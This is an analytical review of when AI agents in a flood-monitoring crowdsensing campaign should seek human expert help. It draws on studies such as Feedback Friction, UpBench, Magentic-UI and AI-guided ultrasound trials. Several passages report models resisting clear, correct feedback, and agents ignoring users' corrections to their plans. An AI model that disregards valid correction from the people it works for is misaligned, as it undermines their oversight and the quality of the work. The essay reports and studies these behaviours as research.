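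For a disputed reading, the supervisor should tell the hydrologist that the AI is unsure but withhold the AI's number until the hydrologist has read the gauge, so that each reading can be checked against the other. Software can easily reveal the number by accident. The MCP specification lets a form include default values and recommends that applications fill them in automatically. A form pre-filled with 2.4 metres would show the hydrologist the AI's prediction, so the box should start empty.

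### Discussing the answer

Zhu and colleagues want people and agents to settle problems in ordinary conversation, whereas MCP's forms accept only text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. Conversation is better for working out what is wrong, since the hydrologist may need to ask which way the wind is blowing or request another photo. The final answer should go in a form, which can reject an impossible level and saves the supervisor from having to extract a number from a paragraph. Any list of options should include "none of these".

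The system also needs to know why a question has gone unanswered. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes a person who declines a request from one who cancels it by closing the window. It suggests offering an alternative after a decline and asking again later after a cancellation. A hydrologist who declines because the gauge photos are hopeless has given a useful answer, and the supervisor should consider emergency mode. A closed window may only mean the hydrologist was busy. Neither signal arrives if the hydrologist never opens the message, so the request still needs a deadline.

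### Relay or direct contact?

When the AI supervisor is the only link between the worker and the hydrologist, the problem passes from the worker to the supervisor to the hydrologist, and the answer returns the same way, making four transfers. If each transfer independently preserved every essential detail 95% of the time, a figure invented for illustration, the details would survive the whole trip only 81% of the time. Direct contact would need only two transfers, raising the figure to 90%.

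The terrorist-plot experiment shows how such losses spread in a chain of people. Each group's output became the next group's input, and Li and colleagues found three patterns:

- Some errors were inherited. The target was the New York Stock Exchange, but workers who saw one document at a time rejected the document that pointed to it, so nobody later in that chain could choose it.
- Some errors compounded. Workers built new mistakes on irrelevant facts that earlier groups had let through.
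- Some errors disappeared by accident, when later workers couldn't connect a false lead to the known facts and dropped it.

One worker wrote that a suspect would pick up a carpet, when he actually owned the carpet shop. That mistake reached the final account of the plot, and three of four extra writers who received the same material repeated it. The final account contained all six key facts when the input was correct, but only one when the input came from earlier workers. Most workers took their material as correct, even though they knew other workers had produced it.

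The experiment can't show whether LLM agents lose more or less information than low-paid crowd workers do, but agents could plausibly make the same kind of mistake. A supervisor could turn "move back from the pier" into "move back to the pier", and the AI worker would have no reason to doubt the instruction.

Zhu and colleagues say that human workers who talk directly to the requester avoid the distortions that automated task design can introduce. The same reasoning favours letting the hydrologist talk directly to the AI worker. The agents in HiL-Bench and the trash-collecting robot also contacted their helpers directly, so their results don't include losses from relaying messages.

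Relaying messages through the supervisor does have advantages. The supervisor can turn "stay back and zoom" into a distance and a camera setting, and it can reject advice that would break a flight limit. It can also give a more balanced account of the failure than a worker that is still relying on its own misreading.

A campaign could get most of both benefits by putting the hydrologist, the supervisor and the AI worker in one conversation. Zhu and colleagues describe "hierarchical discussions", which are layered conversations between people and agents, but they don't apply the idea to failures. The supervisor would forward the hydrologist's exact words along with its own instructions. As a similar safeguard, Shaikh sends the original question along with a summary when a weaker model hands over to a stronger one. The AI worker could then state its plan before takeoff, as pilots repeat instructions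 to air traffic controllers. This would take a few seconds, and the hydrologist would immediately notice "back to the pier" in the plan.

### Will the AI worker use the advice?

An agent may not act on advice even when the advice arrives intact. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models used nearly ideal feedback. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error without revealing the answer, and the model tried again, for up to ten rounds. GPT-4.1 mini had the right answer and sometimes a full solution. The test covered five models from 2024 and 2025, including two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks such as contest mathematics, science questions and multiplication.

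The models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then slowed and generally levelled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, even the best models remained 15–25% short. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the problems that the two Claude versions never solved. On the four tasks they report, resistance to clear, correct feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of these failures, and bad feedback for most of the rest. They found no clear link between this resistance and either overconfidence or familiarity with a topic.

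More informative feedback did help. On the contest problems, Llama 4 Scout's final accuracy was 33.3 percentage points higher with detailed explanations than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. That is a difference of ten problems, because the contest has only 30.

These results probably overstate the difficulty at the bridge, because the models are old and the feedback deliberately hid the final answer, whereas a hydrologist can give the level or tell the drone where to hover. The results apply most closely to vague advice such as "Avoid the spray", which leaves the worker to figure out where the spray is. An instruction like "Hover 15 metres downstream of the pier and zoom until the scale fills the frame" leaves much less to get wrong.

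On multiple-choice questions, the models also often returned to the same one or two wrong options, even after being corrected. Jiang and colleagues improved the results by generating 25 new answers each time and discarding any that had already failed, although the models still fell short of their targets. A supervisor could similarly record the positions that produced unreadable photos and block the drone from returning to them under the same conditions.

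### Checking the fix and resuming

The AI supervisor's last listed step is to send guidance to the AI worker, so the supervisor has no listed way to check whether the guidance worked. The flood gauge case requires such a check. Zhu and colleagues mention "find-fix-verify", an older crowdsourcing pattern that ends with a separate check, but only as a general way to organise conversations.

The check has two parts, because the worker can misread even a readable photo. First the supervisor, or preferably the hydrologist, confirms that the scale is visible. Then someone reads the level without seeing the worker's number. If the hydrologist is still in the conversation, this takes a few seconds and catches confident misreadings that an ordinary alarm would miss.

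If the new photo is bad too, the supervisor should tell the hydrologist exactly what the drone did. Suppose the hydrologist advised hovering 15 metres away. If the drone hovered at five metres, the worker didn't follow the advice, and the supervisor should repeat it more precisely or call a pilot. If the drone did hover at 15 metres, the advice was wrong or incomplete, and the hydrologist needs to reconsider it. If the supervisor reports only that the photo is "still unreadable", the hydrologist can't tell which of these happened and could abandon a good idea.

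Most of the improvement in the feedback experiment came within four rounds, so a long exchange of corrections is unlikely to be worth the expert's time. Two or three rounds seem a sensible limit for the gauge, though the battery or the city's deadline may require fewer.

Once the fix passes the check, the worker submits the reading and continues with the rest of its job. The supervisor should withdraw the question from any other experts who received it, so that a late answer doesn't restart a completed task. It should also tell the hydrologist what happened, because experts who never learn whether their advice worked have little chance to improve it.

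### Storing the fix for next time

The spray will probably return with the next flood, and the campaign shouldn't have to ask the same question again. The agents in the crowdsensing design have long-term memory for knowledge and skills and short-term memory for the current task. Zhu and colleagues expect this memory to help agents accumulate experience, but they don't explain how to add an expert's solution to it. They also propose storing agents' messages on a blockchain, which would record the hydrologist's advice but wouldn't help a worker find the right message six months later.

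Where to record the fix depends on what the campaign has learned. If the hydrologist explains which of two scales is current, that fact should go into the microtask description, where all AI workers and AI assistants guiding residents will see it. The advice about spray depends more on conditions, so a useful entry would record the pier, the water level and wind at the time, the distance and zoom that worked, and the photos from before and after. Without those details, a worker might hover 15 metres back when the problem is a branch in front of the gauge.

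A stored fix acts as another, cheaper level of help before the call to the hydrologist. Suppose that trying one costs 2 and works 60% of the time, and that calling for help costs 40 on average, as in the earlier example. Trying the stored fix first then costs $2 + 0.4 \times 40 = 18$, less than half as much as calling immediately. But this assumes that the system notices every failure. If a share $u$ of all attempts fails without anyone noticing, and each of those errors costs 400, the average cost becomes

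$$2 + (0.4-u)\times 40 + 400u = 18 + 360u.$$

The saving disappears when $u$ reaches about 6%. Reuse is therefore fairly safe for a camera position, because a bad photo is easy to spot. It is riskier for a rule about how to read the scale. If the hydrologist's rule was wrong, or the supervisor recorded it badly, every later reading would have the same error.

There is little evidence on whether storing human fixes would make agents ask for help less often. In the experiments described earlier, systems learned from correct answers or from their own failures. None of these experiments gave an agent an expert's past solution and then counted its later requests for help.

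A campaign could test this by giving the stored fixes to a random half of its AI workers and comparing the two groups over several storms. It would need to count calls for help and also check a random sample of photos for errors. A worker that applies an old fix to the wrong problem also stops asking for help, so calls could fall while the readings get worse.

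## Does expert help improve results?

The crowdsensing design assumes that an agent in trouble will do better with a hydrologist's advice than without it. Several experiments with other systems have measured how human help affects a robot's or an LLM agent's performance, and most found an improvement. It is much less clear how often a person was needed, since a random change of direction, a second attempt or a better model might have worked on many of the same tasks.

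### Robots searching for a gas leak

The closest experiments come from researchers who also worked on the crowdsensing proposal, and they test source search, the problem from which the proposal took its three stages of conversation. In source search, an algorithm steers a robot towards a gas leak or a fire, but it sometimes keeps the robot in the wrong area or sends it around the same loop forever.

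Zhao, Zhu and colleagues built a system that passes these problems to people (*Leveraging Human-AI Collaboration in Crowd-Powered Source Search*, 2023). Experts and non-experts completed 704 tasks across 200 searches, or about 3.5 per search. A campaign that called people this often would hardly be autonomous, but this rate comes from crowded maps, which the group uses because a robot in open space doesn't need help.

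Two years later, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AutoS2earch*, compared human help with several ways of doing without it. Their simulated robot searched 20 maps, ten times each, and succeeded if it found the source within 400 steps. It ran Infotaxis, an algorithm that chooses moves by how much they should reveal about the source's location. In all but the plain version, a simple rule detected that the robot was stuck, and the system then responded in one of these ways:

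| Response when the robot is stuck | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| None (algorithm alone) | 78.5% |
| Go to a random place | 88% |
| Pick one of four directions at random | 90% |
| Let GPT-4o pick the direction | 97% |
| Ask a person | 100% |

In the GPT-4o version, the first call to the model describes up to four areas on the map, noting how close each is to the likely source and how much unexplored ground surrounds it. The second call picks one of these areas using a list of priorities based on human reasoning.

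Human help raised the success rate by 21.5 percentage points over the algorithm alone. Picking a direction at random raised it by 11.5 points, so more than half of the benefit came from noticing that the robot was stuck and sending it somewhere else. Human judgement added the other ten points, and GPT-4o achieved seven of those ten.

People took about half a minute per task. If a task is one request for help, and a search needs 3.5 requests, then 100 searches take about three hours of human time. They produce ten more successes than random directions would, so each extra success takes about 18 minutes. If a task is a whole search, each extra success takes only about five minutes. Either is well worth the time for finding a gas leak, but may be too long for one noise reading on a quiet street. GPT-4o was not much faster, at 26 seconds on average, but using it doesn't require recruiting anyone.

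Experts and non-experts both reached 100% in similar times. That makes sense because choosing a direction on a map takes ordinary spatial reasoning. A hydrologist could well do better than a resident at reading a gauge with two scales. Participants in this comparison used what the researchers call "aided control", and no group steered the robot throughout, so the results don't show whether advice works better than takeover.

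Three human raters compared GPT-4o's reasoning with their own, which gives some idea of what people were adding. The model stuck rigidly to its list of priorities, which put closeness to the likely source ahead of unexplored ground. When two areas were about equally close but one had far more unexplored ground, people chose that one. Zhu, Ji and colleagues added rules for this, but the model still struggled.

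This result may not fully carry over to the flood gauge, because the robot's failures were easy to detect and the helper had only four options. More importantly, the robot ran a search algorithm, so GPT-4o could look at the map as a whole when the robot could not. The AI worker at the bridge is already a language model that has looked at the photo. Asking a second copy would probably add less than GPT-4o did for the robot, which is a reason to ask the hydrologist instead.

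Some of the researchers who proposed calling experts in emergencies have since moved towards using people less. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Method of Heuristic Human-LLM Collaborative Source Search*, argue that human intervention made the earlier methods poor value for money. In their method, a model that can read images takes over much of the problem-solving, guided by a strategy that balances exploring new areas against heading for the most likely source.

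### Feedback on real freelance jobs

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, has tested human help on a much wider range of work. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for, including data entry, translation, engineering and writing. An agent attempted each job, and an experienced freelancer marked the result against a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements. The job counted as complete only if the result met every critical and important requirement. If the job failed, the agent could try again with the freelancer's written comments.

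| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Expert feedback improved results, but most failed jobs were still not completed. The percentages imply that Claude completed about 37 of the 159 jobs it retried. Some failed jobs never got a second attempt, so the completion rates slightly understate what feedback could have achieved.

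The choice of model mattered more than the expert freelancer's feedback. Claude completed more jobs on its first attempt than either of the other models did after feedback. Someone using GPT-5 would have gained 14 percentage points by hiring the freelancer and 20 by switching to Claude. The agents were deliberately basic and had no web access, and all three models are well behind today's best, so a current agent would probably complete many more of these jobs alone.

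It is unclear whether advice becomes less useful as models improve. In engineering and architecture, the largest category with 91 jobs, feedback raised Gemini's completion rate from 33% to 56% but Claude's only from 56% to 60%. The freelancers seem to have mostly made up for weaknesses that Claude didn't have. Across all jobs, though, Claude had the highest rescue rate. A stronger model may leave fewer easy failures to fix but make better use of advice.

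The freelancers spent most of their effort on jobs that their comments didn't rescue. Yi and colleagues asked for requirements that each take no more than a minute or two to check, so marking a job with ten requirements should take at most 20 minutes. Someone had to mark all 322 first attempts to find the failures, which for Claude means almost nine reviews per rescued job, not counting reviews of second attempts.

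Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the job. If the agent alone succeeds with chance $s_L$ at cost $c_L$, and the agent with help succeeds with chance $s_H$ at cost $c_H$, then help pays when the job is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{c_H-c_L}{s_H-s_L}.$$

Suppose feedback adds $10 to the average cost of a job. With Claude's gain of 11.5 percentage points, feedback is worth paying for only on jobs worth more than about $87. If a second attempt without feedback would have achieved half of that gain, the threshold rises to about $174. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run second attempts without feedback, so the correct threshold is unknown.

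Feedback in UpBench was also better targeted than a campaign could expect. The comments went through the same checklist that decided whether the agent's second attempt passed, whereas the hydrologist has no correct river readings to check against. On the other hand, many of the UpBench jobs were far more complicated than a gauge reading, which has one number to get right.

### Advice during the task

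The freelancers commented on finished work, whereas in parallel mode the supervisor would call the hydrologist while the work was still under way. *Magentic-UI*, which presented the shared web browser described earlier, tested a setup closer to parallel mode, using GPT-4o agents on 162 questions from GAIA. Questions in this benchmark may require web searches, reading files or writing code.

A language model simulated the human user in two setups. One used o4-mini, which is stronger than GPT-4o but had no tools. The other used GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving the question. The simulated user commented on the agents' plan at the start, answered if they asked for help, and supplied a final answer if they had none.

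| Simulated user | Correct answers | Questions on which agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Same model with a human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The developers present this as evidence that light human feedback can greatly improve results, but the requests for help can't explain most of the improvement. The score rose by almost 22 points, and help on 10% of the questions could add at most ten, even if every request had turned a failure into a success. The rest must have come from comments on the initial plan, final answers that the user supplied, or chance variation between runs.

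The biggest concern is that the user with the plan supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, and the human-written plans often contained the correct answer. The developers tuned the instructions to stop the user from revealing it and found leaks in only 6% of tasks, but that figure covers only tasks on which the agents produced their own final answer. The 51.9% therefore includes tasks the agents completed with help, tasks the user completed for them, and probably some answers copied from the plans. In the crowdsensing design, supplying the final answer would count as emergency mode.

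When the expert is a stronger model, using that model from the start may work as well as calling it for advice. The same system running entirely on o4-mini, without any user, scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test questions, almost exactly what the GPT-4o agents achieved with o4-mini advising them. The two sets of questions differ, so the match could be a coincidence. A campaign can't replace the drone's model with a human expert such as a hydrologist, so this alternative applies only when the expert is another model.

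Simulated users are also unusually helpful, because they answer immediately and never get tired. The developers argue that their results are nevertheless a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can intervene at any time without waiting for the agent to ask. A separate study gives their argument some support. In it, 12 people each spent an hour with the system, supervising three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. One participant noticed that the agent had assumed the user was not a Washington resident, which affected the aquarium price. If an agent does not detect that it has made such an assumption, nothing prompts it to ask the user.

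But the participants had trouble getting the agents to use their corrections. Three of the 12 complained that the system hadn't integrated their changes to the plan, and several wanted to correct an earlier step and rerun the task from there. Two couldn't get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, even when they took part themselves. Slow responses were the most common complaint. The study didn't compare success rates with and without people, so it shows what kinds of error humans can catch but not how many more tasks succeed with their help.

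### Working as a team

Some systems keep the person involved throughout. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a person and an agent share a workspace, where either can edit the work or send a message at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper.

Real users preferred the work of the best collaborative agent to that of a fully autonomous one in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research writing. The preference was strongest for travel plans, where a good result depends on what the traveller likes, which the agent can't know until the traveller says so. The correct water level doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so the gain from collaboration could easily be smaller for a gauge reading than for any of these tasks.

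The results are less favourable in the simulated experiments, where GPT-4o played the user and received extra information about each task. The table compares a GPT-4o agent working alone with the basic collaborative version. The quality scores count only work delivered within the step limit. The overall scores, which are not in the paper, account for undelivered work by multiplying quality by the share delivered.

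| Task | Delivered: alone | Delivered: with user | Quality: alone | Quality: with user | Overall: alone | Overall: with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 87.3% | 74.5% | 0.591 | 0.641 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Research writing | 96.0% | 98.0% | 0.583 | 0.588 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Data analysis | 99.1% | 92.7% | 0.408 | 0.311 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

In travel planning, the user's help improved the plans the agent delivered, but the agent failed to deliver so many that the overall score fell. In data analysis, help made the agent both less likely to finish and less accurate when it did. Shao and colleagues attribute the unfinished work to poor communication and coordination, which used up the available steps. Even with real users, they found communication failures in 65% of cases and failures to keep track of the situation in 40%.

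Scoring missing work as zero may be too harsh for a flood, where a missing reading can do less harm than a wrong one. But the experiment shows that consultation can use up the time an agent needs to finish, and a drone has much less time than an agent writing a travel plan. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably communicate better. Shao and colleagues also tested agents with an extra planning step, and their best collaborative agents outperformed the autonomous ones.

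A hydrologist with other work to do couldn't take part like this for every microtask. CowPilot, a web-browsing system that Shao and colleagues describe, requires similar attention because the user can pause the agent, reject its next action or choose a different one at every step. The crowdsensing design calls the expert only after a failure, so it would take much less of the expert's time but miss the small corrections that a person watching the screen could make.

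### How can two heads be worse than one?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most comprehensive review of such combinations, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the human was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

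For example, suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a person does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The person sees both answers and makes the final decision. They disagree on 26% of the questions, with the AI right on 18% of all questions and the person right on 8%. If the person can't tell who is right and chooses at random, the pair gets 85% right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person must choose correctly in more than about 69% (18/26) of the disagreements.

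With perfect choices about which partner to trust, the pair would reach 98%, so better choices could improve results a lot. People often choose poorly, as they did in the wildlife-camera experiment.

A human and a machine together can outperform either alone when each does the part it is good at. For example, Chiou and colleagues studied switching between levels of autonomy, which lets an operator leave the driving to a robot while busy with something else and take over when the robot has trouble navigating.

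The UpBench results don't contradict the review, because the comparisons are different. In UpBench, the agent got advice only after an expert had found that the job had failed, so the success rate on those jobs started at zero. Bad advice could waste time, but it couldn't lower the completion rate. In the experiments that the review covers, the human could usually also spoil an answer that the AI had got right.

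A campaign would be somewhere in between, because its supervisor also raises false alarms. Take the earlier example in which a supervisor flags 135 readings, of which 40 are wrong and 95 are right, and suppose that the hydrologist's reading always replaces the agent's. If the hydrologist reads 90% of them correctly, they fix 36 errors and introduce nine or ten. At 65%, they fix 26 and introduce about 33, so the campaign would have done better without the hydrologist. The break-even accuracy is 95 out of 135, or about 70%.

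Experts should easily beat 70% on sharp photos, but they may not on photos that an agent has already failed to read. The break-even point also rises with the share of false alarms, so if the AI workers make fewer errors but the supervisor flags just as many correct readings, the hydrologist has to be more accurate to do more good than harm. The campaign can reduce this risk by asking the hydrologist to answer "unreadable" when unsure, and by keeping the original photo so that someone can settle a disagreement.

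### When did help work?

Help improved results most when the helper had information the agent lacked. In the GAIA experiment, a user with the same model as the agent and a human-written plan raised the score by almost 22 points, while a stronger model without the plan raised it by about 12. The plans contained some of the answers, so this comparison overstates the advantage of knowledge. But HiL-Bench also suggests that knowledge matters, since most of the models it tested could do the tasks once they had the missing facts. For the bridge, a hydrologist who knows that the city replaced the gauge last year would probably help more than a cleverer general-purpose adviser.

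The help also has to be in a form the agent can use. A source-search robot always carries out the human's answer, because the answer is a direction that ordinary navigation software can follow. People using *Magentic-UI* gave more complicated instructions, which the agents sometimes ignored. If the hydrologist can say "hover here" by pointing at a map, the result should be closer to source search than to *Magentic-UI*.

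In source search, the system also had the advantage of calling for help while success was still possible. A robot that has been going in circles can still reach the source within its 400 steps. In the bridge example, a call at 3:05 leaves time for a new photo, but a call at 3:28 may not.

### A retry or a stronger model

A failed task is sometimes bad luck, since language models give different answers on different attempts. If an agent had a 70% chance of completing each of 50 easier jobs and a 10% chance of completing each of 50 harder ones, it would complete 40% on the first attempt on average, about the same as Claude in UpBench. The 60 failures would include 15 easier jobs and 45 harder ones. A second attempt without any advice would rescue an average of 10.5 of the easier jobs and 4.5 of the harder ones, or 25% of the failures.

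Claude's rescue rate with expert feedback was 23%, so a plain retry could, in principle, explain all of the effect or none of it. If the agent always completes the same 40% of jobs and always fails the other 60%, retrying never helps and the expert feedback accounts for the whole effect. The retry's share is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the published completion rates.

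The comparison needs to send each failed task to three groups: the same agent for a second attempt, a stronger model, and the same agent with a person's advice. All three should be told that the first attempt failed, since that information is useful by itself, but only the third should be told what the person thinks went wrong. The random directions in source search come closest to the retry group, and GPT-4o comes closest to the stronger model. The feedback experiment by Jiang and colleagues and Shaikh's programming test each covered part of this comparison, but in both the help came from a model instead of a person.

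Settling whether expert help improves results would take a fairly large experiment. If retries rescue 25% of failures and human advice rescues 35%, each group needs about 330 failed tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups with separate tasks would need about 1,000 failures. If one microtask in five fails, a guess made in the crowdsensing design, the campaign would need about 5,000 microtasks. For misread photos, the campaign could save effort by giving all three groups the same recorded photos, as long as no hydrologist sees the other groups' answers. That wouldn't work for a drone that can't get a readable photo, because the wind and the river change between attempts.

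Some campaigns don't need to wait for the result. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a retry costs 1, a call to the hydrologist costs 10 and a wrong flood level costs 400. Calling the hydrologist is better if it rescues just over two more failures in every hundred than retrying does. An expert who knows the river would very likely manage that. If an error costs only 20, as it might for a noise reading, the expert would have to rescue 45 more in every hundred. In source search, people rescued every failure and random directions rescued about half, so human help would only just meet that requirement.

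## Can people finish the task when the agent cannot?

Emergency mode, in which humans do the task themselves or go to the site, depends on Zhu and colleagues' claim that even people "without specialized knowledge or abilities" can complete microtasks if an AI assistant guides them. But this mode starts only after an AI worker and a remote expert have failed, and the assistant is the same kind of system as the worker. If the worker couldn't determine which of two scales on a gauge was current, the assistant probably can't tell a resident which one to use.

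A resident can get past a physical obstacle that stops the agent, just as first responders can move a stalled robotaxi without being better drivers than its software. But if the agent misunderstood the task, the assistant may pass the misunderstanding on to someone who has no reason to question it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an amateur with an AI assistant can finish a task after both an agent and an expert have failed. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI-guided ultrasound, language models that coach people through physical tasks, and robots that ask strangers for help.

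### Nurses with an ultrasound probe

Heart ultrasound suits AI guidance because software can assess the image, but a person must hold the probe. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes the first large trial of this guidance. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then scanned 240 patients, following software instructions on how to move the probe. The review reports that experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the heart's main pumping chamber and to look for fluid around the heart. This figure does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

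*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested a different program with eight nurses in France and the United States. Each nurse had half a day of training and up to nine practice patients. All 240 of their exams were good enough for the four main questions, but only 78% were good enough for doctors to assess the size of the large vein that returns blood to the heart, compared with 98% of the experts' exams. The software's maker funded the trial. No nurses worked without the software, so the trial can't show how much the guidance contributed.

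The most useful result for crowdsensing is how quality varied with the way the nurses saved each clip.

| How the nurse saved the clip | Share of clips | Good enough for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepted the view and recorded it | 67.4% | 99.7% |
| Software offered the best clip so far | 21.3% | 93.9% |
| Nurse recorded it manually | 11.3% | 40.5% |

These figures imply that about four-fifths of the unusable clips were among the 11% that the nurses recorded manually. Those patients were probably harder to scan, so the nurses' judgement may not have been at fault. But the software's acceptance was a very reliable sign of a good picture. At the bridge, a phone app could similarly reject photos until the scale is in focus, and several rejections in a row would be a signal to send someone else. The app still could not check whether the resident had found the right gauge.

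Results were worse outside large hospitals. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026), six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers in rural and remote Australia trained for two half-days on the same brand of guidance software that the nurses in the first trial used. They then scanned 181 patients and got usable images from beside the breastbone in 72%, from near the tip of the heart in 55%, and from both positions in only 45%. Wright and colleagues consider this good enough for occasional use when no sonographer is available, but not for routine work.

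In one of the earlier studies they review, the operators had about as much preparation as a resident at the bridge would. Mears and colleagues (2024) gave 42 staff in a neurology ward a ten-minute introduction, and half of them did no more than two scans. About 51% of the images from beside the breastbone were usable, but only 28% of those from one of the positions near the tip of the heart were. The resident should do better, because photographing a large ruler is far easier than imaging a heart. Still, the studies suggest that a few hours of practice make a large difference, and the resident wouldn't have had that practice.

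Two smaller studies compared novices with and without AI. In *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment*, a study of emergency scans for internal bleeding, 84% of guided scans were acceptable, compared with 68% of unguided ones. Guided scans took about 14 seconds longer. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* reports no immediate gain for one view of the abdomen. The software in that study labelled organs and graded the image, while the heart programs also told users which way to move. That may explain the difference, though the scans and operators differed too.

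All of these programs do one narrow job, and experts had defined in advance what a good picture looks like. An LLM writing instructions for a bridge it has never seen has no such standard.

### When a language model gives the instructions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant trial. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology procedures without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading LLMs. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. Participants with LLMs got further through most of the steps. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though chance could just about explain that difference.

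The benefit was uneven because, as the chat logs show, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but frequently recommended the wrong materials for another procedure. Participants with LLMs sent in their first orders sooner than the others but ordered the correct materials about as often. As the objection to emergency mode predicts, the guidance helped people carry out steps the model got right and did little for them where it was wrong. Current models have considerably more knowledge than those of mid-2025, and weeks of laboratory work are much harder than taking a photo, so the overall failure rate is weak evidence about how people would do with gauges.

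An AI assistant is also supposed to watch the person and correct mistakes. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with videos of people cooking, exercising and handling equipment. At each test point, a model saw the last minute of video and had to either say something useful or stay silent. Gemini 3 Pro balanced the two best, but it stayed silent at about a third of the moments that called for a comment and spoke at about half of the moments that didn't. Both models with a detailed breakdown were better at giving the next instruction than at noticing errors. When a cook in one video reached for sauce, the models should have warned them to use marinara, not salsa, but several simply said how much sauce to add. An assistant with the same habit might praise the resident's photo for being sharp without noticing that it shows the wrong pier.

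Good monitoring can help a lot, though. In an assembly experiment, *TanCRAFT* (2026) compared no feedback, reactive warnings given after a mistake, and predictive warnings given before one. Participants made an average of 4.9, about 2 and 0.9 mistakes respectively, and their success rates were 45%, 50% and 70%. A predictive warning for the resident would be "the gauge is on the next pier", given before they take the photo, but the assistant has to know which pier is right to give it.

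### Asking a stranger for help

In the closest test of emergency mode, people tried to rescue a failed robot in a browser game. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), human players wrote requests on the robot's behalf, such as which two parts to connect. "Expert" helpers also received reference information, such as labels on the parts, and "novices" did not. The two groups didn't otherwise differ in skill. Given the same request, experts succeeded 77% of the time and novices 60%.

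The wording mattered most in the repair task, where the parts had invented names.

| How the request identified the parts | Expert success | Novice success |
|---|---|---|
| By name only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| By name and appearance | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| By appearance only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

People who describe parts well may also write better requests overall, so the description might not explain the whole difference. Describing the part is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort. Many residents would be baffled by "photograph the staff gauge on the downstream face", so it would be clearer to write "photograph the tall white board with black numbers, like a giant ruler".

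Ekpo and colleagues then had three recent language models write the requests. Experts succeeded in 73.9% of attempts and novices in 57.5%. The models had the correct solution, and the helpers only had to carry it out. Emergency mode should work best in this situation, yet more than two in five novice attempts failed. But the helpers got a single message and couldn't ask questions. An assistant that talks the resident through each step and looks at the photos should do better, provided it detects when the resident is confused.

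### Choosing a worker in two minutes

Some residents will be more careful than others, and the campaign may have only minutes to choose among them. Machlev and Sarne (2020) studied this problem in *Predicting Crowdworkers' Performance as Human-Sensors for Robot Navigation* with 74 people recruited online. Each spent 15 minutes marking pelicans on a map of a fish pond so that a simulated robotic boat could chase the birds away. With a worker's help, the boat deterred 465 of 750 birds on average. It deterred 286 by following a fixed route without human help, which was more than it deterred with a few of the workers.

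The number of birds deterred in the first two minutes correlated strongly with the final score (0.74), but a real system couldn't measure how many birds it had missed. Machlev and Sarne therefore used data it could observe, such as clicks, cancelled marks and time the boat spent idle. At first their predictions were poor. The workers used two strategies. Most marked as many birds as they could, as instructed, but the other 30 marked only one to three at a time, which let them steer the boat themselves. Software could tell the two groups apart after two minutes with 86% accuracy. It could then predict scores fairly well for the workers who followed instructions, but still poorly for those who steered.

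Replacing workers with low predicted scores would have raised the average score from 465 to 496, and perfect predictions would have raised it to 511. The "67 percent performance improvement" in the paper's introduction is the share of this possible gain that the method achieved. The average score itself would have risen by less than 7%. These figures come from replaying recorded sessions and choosing the best cut-off afterwards, so the gain in live use could be smaller.

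A campaign could ask volunteers to read three old gauge photos before they set out. A gauge reading is a single short task, so the campaign couldn't watch someone do it for two minutes and then switch. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of volunteers are careful and read a photo correctly 95% of the time, while the other 20% are careless and do so only 60% of the time. If the campaign accepts only those who get all three right, the share of careless readers falls from 20% to about 6%. It also loses about one careful reader in seven, which may be too many if only two people live near the bridge.

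The boat experiment also gives a reason not to reject everyone who departs from the instructions. The workers who steered the boat scored about as well as those who marked far more birds. Similarly, a resident told to "stand at the east end" does the job better by standing elsewhere if the east end is under water.

### A resident or a flood team?

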